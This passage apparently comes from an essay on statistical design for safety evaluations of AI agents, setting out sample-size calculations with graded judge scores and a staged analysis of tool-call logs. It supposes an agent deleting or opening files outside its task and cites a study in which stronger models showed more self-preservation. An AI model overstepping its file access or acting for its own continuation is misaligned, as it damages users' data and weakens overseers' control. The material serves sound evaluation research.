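The developer can also get more information from ordinary tasks by grading outputs instead of labeling them pass or fail. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) used a judge model to score outputs from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (overtly harmful), then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

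The usual model for such grades is proportional odds. It assumes that a factor multiplies the odds of reaching grade 2 or higher, grade 3 or higher, and so on, all by the same number. For a factor with equal numbers of samples at its two levels, the total sample size is:

N = 12 × 7.85 / [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σπ³)]

π is the share of samples with each grade, and the sum runs over all the grades. With two grades, an average failure rate of 1%, and an odds ratio of 2, N is about 6,600.

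Suppose 80% of the agent's samples have grade 1, 12% grade 2, 5% grade 3, 2% grade 4 and 1% grade 5, where grade 5 is an unsafe call. The sum of the cubed shares is 0.514, and N falls to about 400. If 95% of samples had grade 1, N would be about 1,400. The reduction in N depends almost entirely on the share of samples above grade 1, and the split among the higher grades hardly matters.

The saving is about as large as from raising the failure rate to 20%, and it has a similar weakness. Most of the information comes from grades 2 and 3, so the result applies to unsafe calls only if the factor affects mild and severe problems alike. A silent operator instruction might make the agent skip polite warnings without making it delete any more files. The graded experiment would then show a strong effect even though the number of unsafe calls had not changed. The 400 samples would contain only about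 four with grade 5, too few to reveal the mistake.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) gives a reason for caution about replacing a rare failure with a more common one. It scored models on 37 behaviours and looked for a general factor behind the scores. Models that did better overall tended to do worse on self-preservation, the only behaviour for which this was true. These results compare models rather than levels of an experimental factor, so they are indirect evidence about such a replacement.

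Average grades are also hard to interpret. On the rescaled 0-to-1 range, an average of 0.01 could mean that 1% of samples are overtly harmful or that 4% have grade 2, with the rest harmless in either case. The style of a response can sway a judge's grades, as it can sway pass/fail labels.

Järviniemi and colleagues see some promise in studying more frequent, lower-stakes behaviour, but accept that people will disagree more about what it shows. The developer could use steps recorded in the tool-call log, which would be less open to dispute than a judge's grades. The log can show whether the agent listed files outside its task, opened them, or tried to delete them. If 20% of samples reach the first step and 5% of those end in a deletion, the overall failure rate is 1%. A factor that doubles the share of samples reaching the first step also doubles the overall failure rate, as long as the 5%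 stays the same.

The developer can check that condition only if the experiment produces enough deletions. It therefore seems best to keep the unsafe call as the main outcome and use the earlier steps for a first screen of about 400 samples. The full experiment of 7,000 samples should contain about 70 deletions, enough to test whether a factor that changes the first step also doubles the number of deletions.
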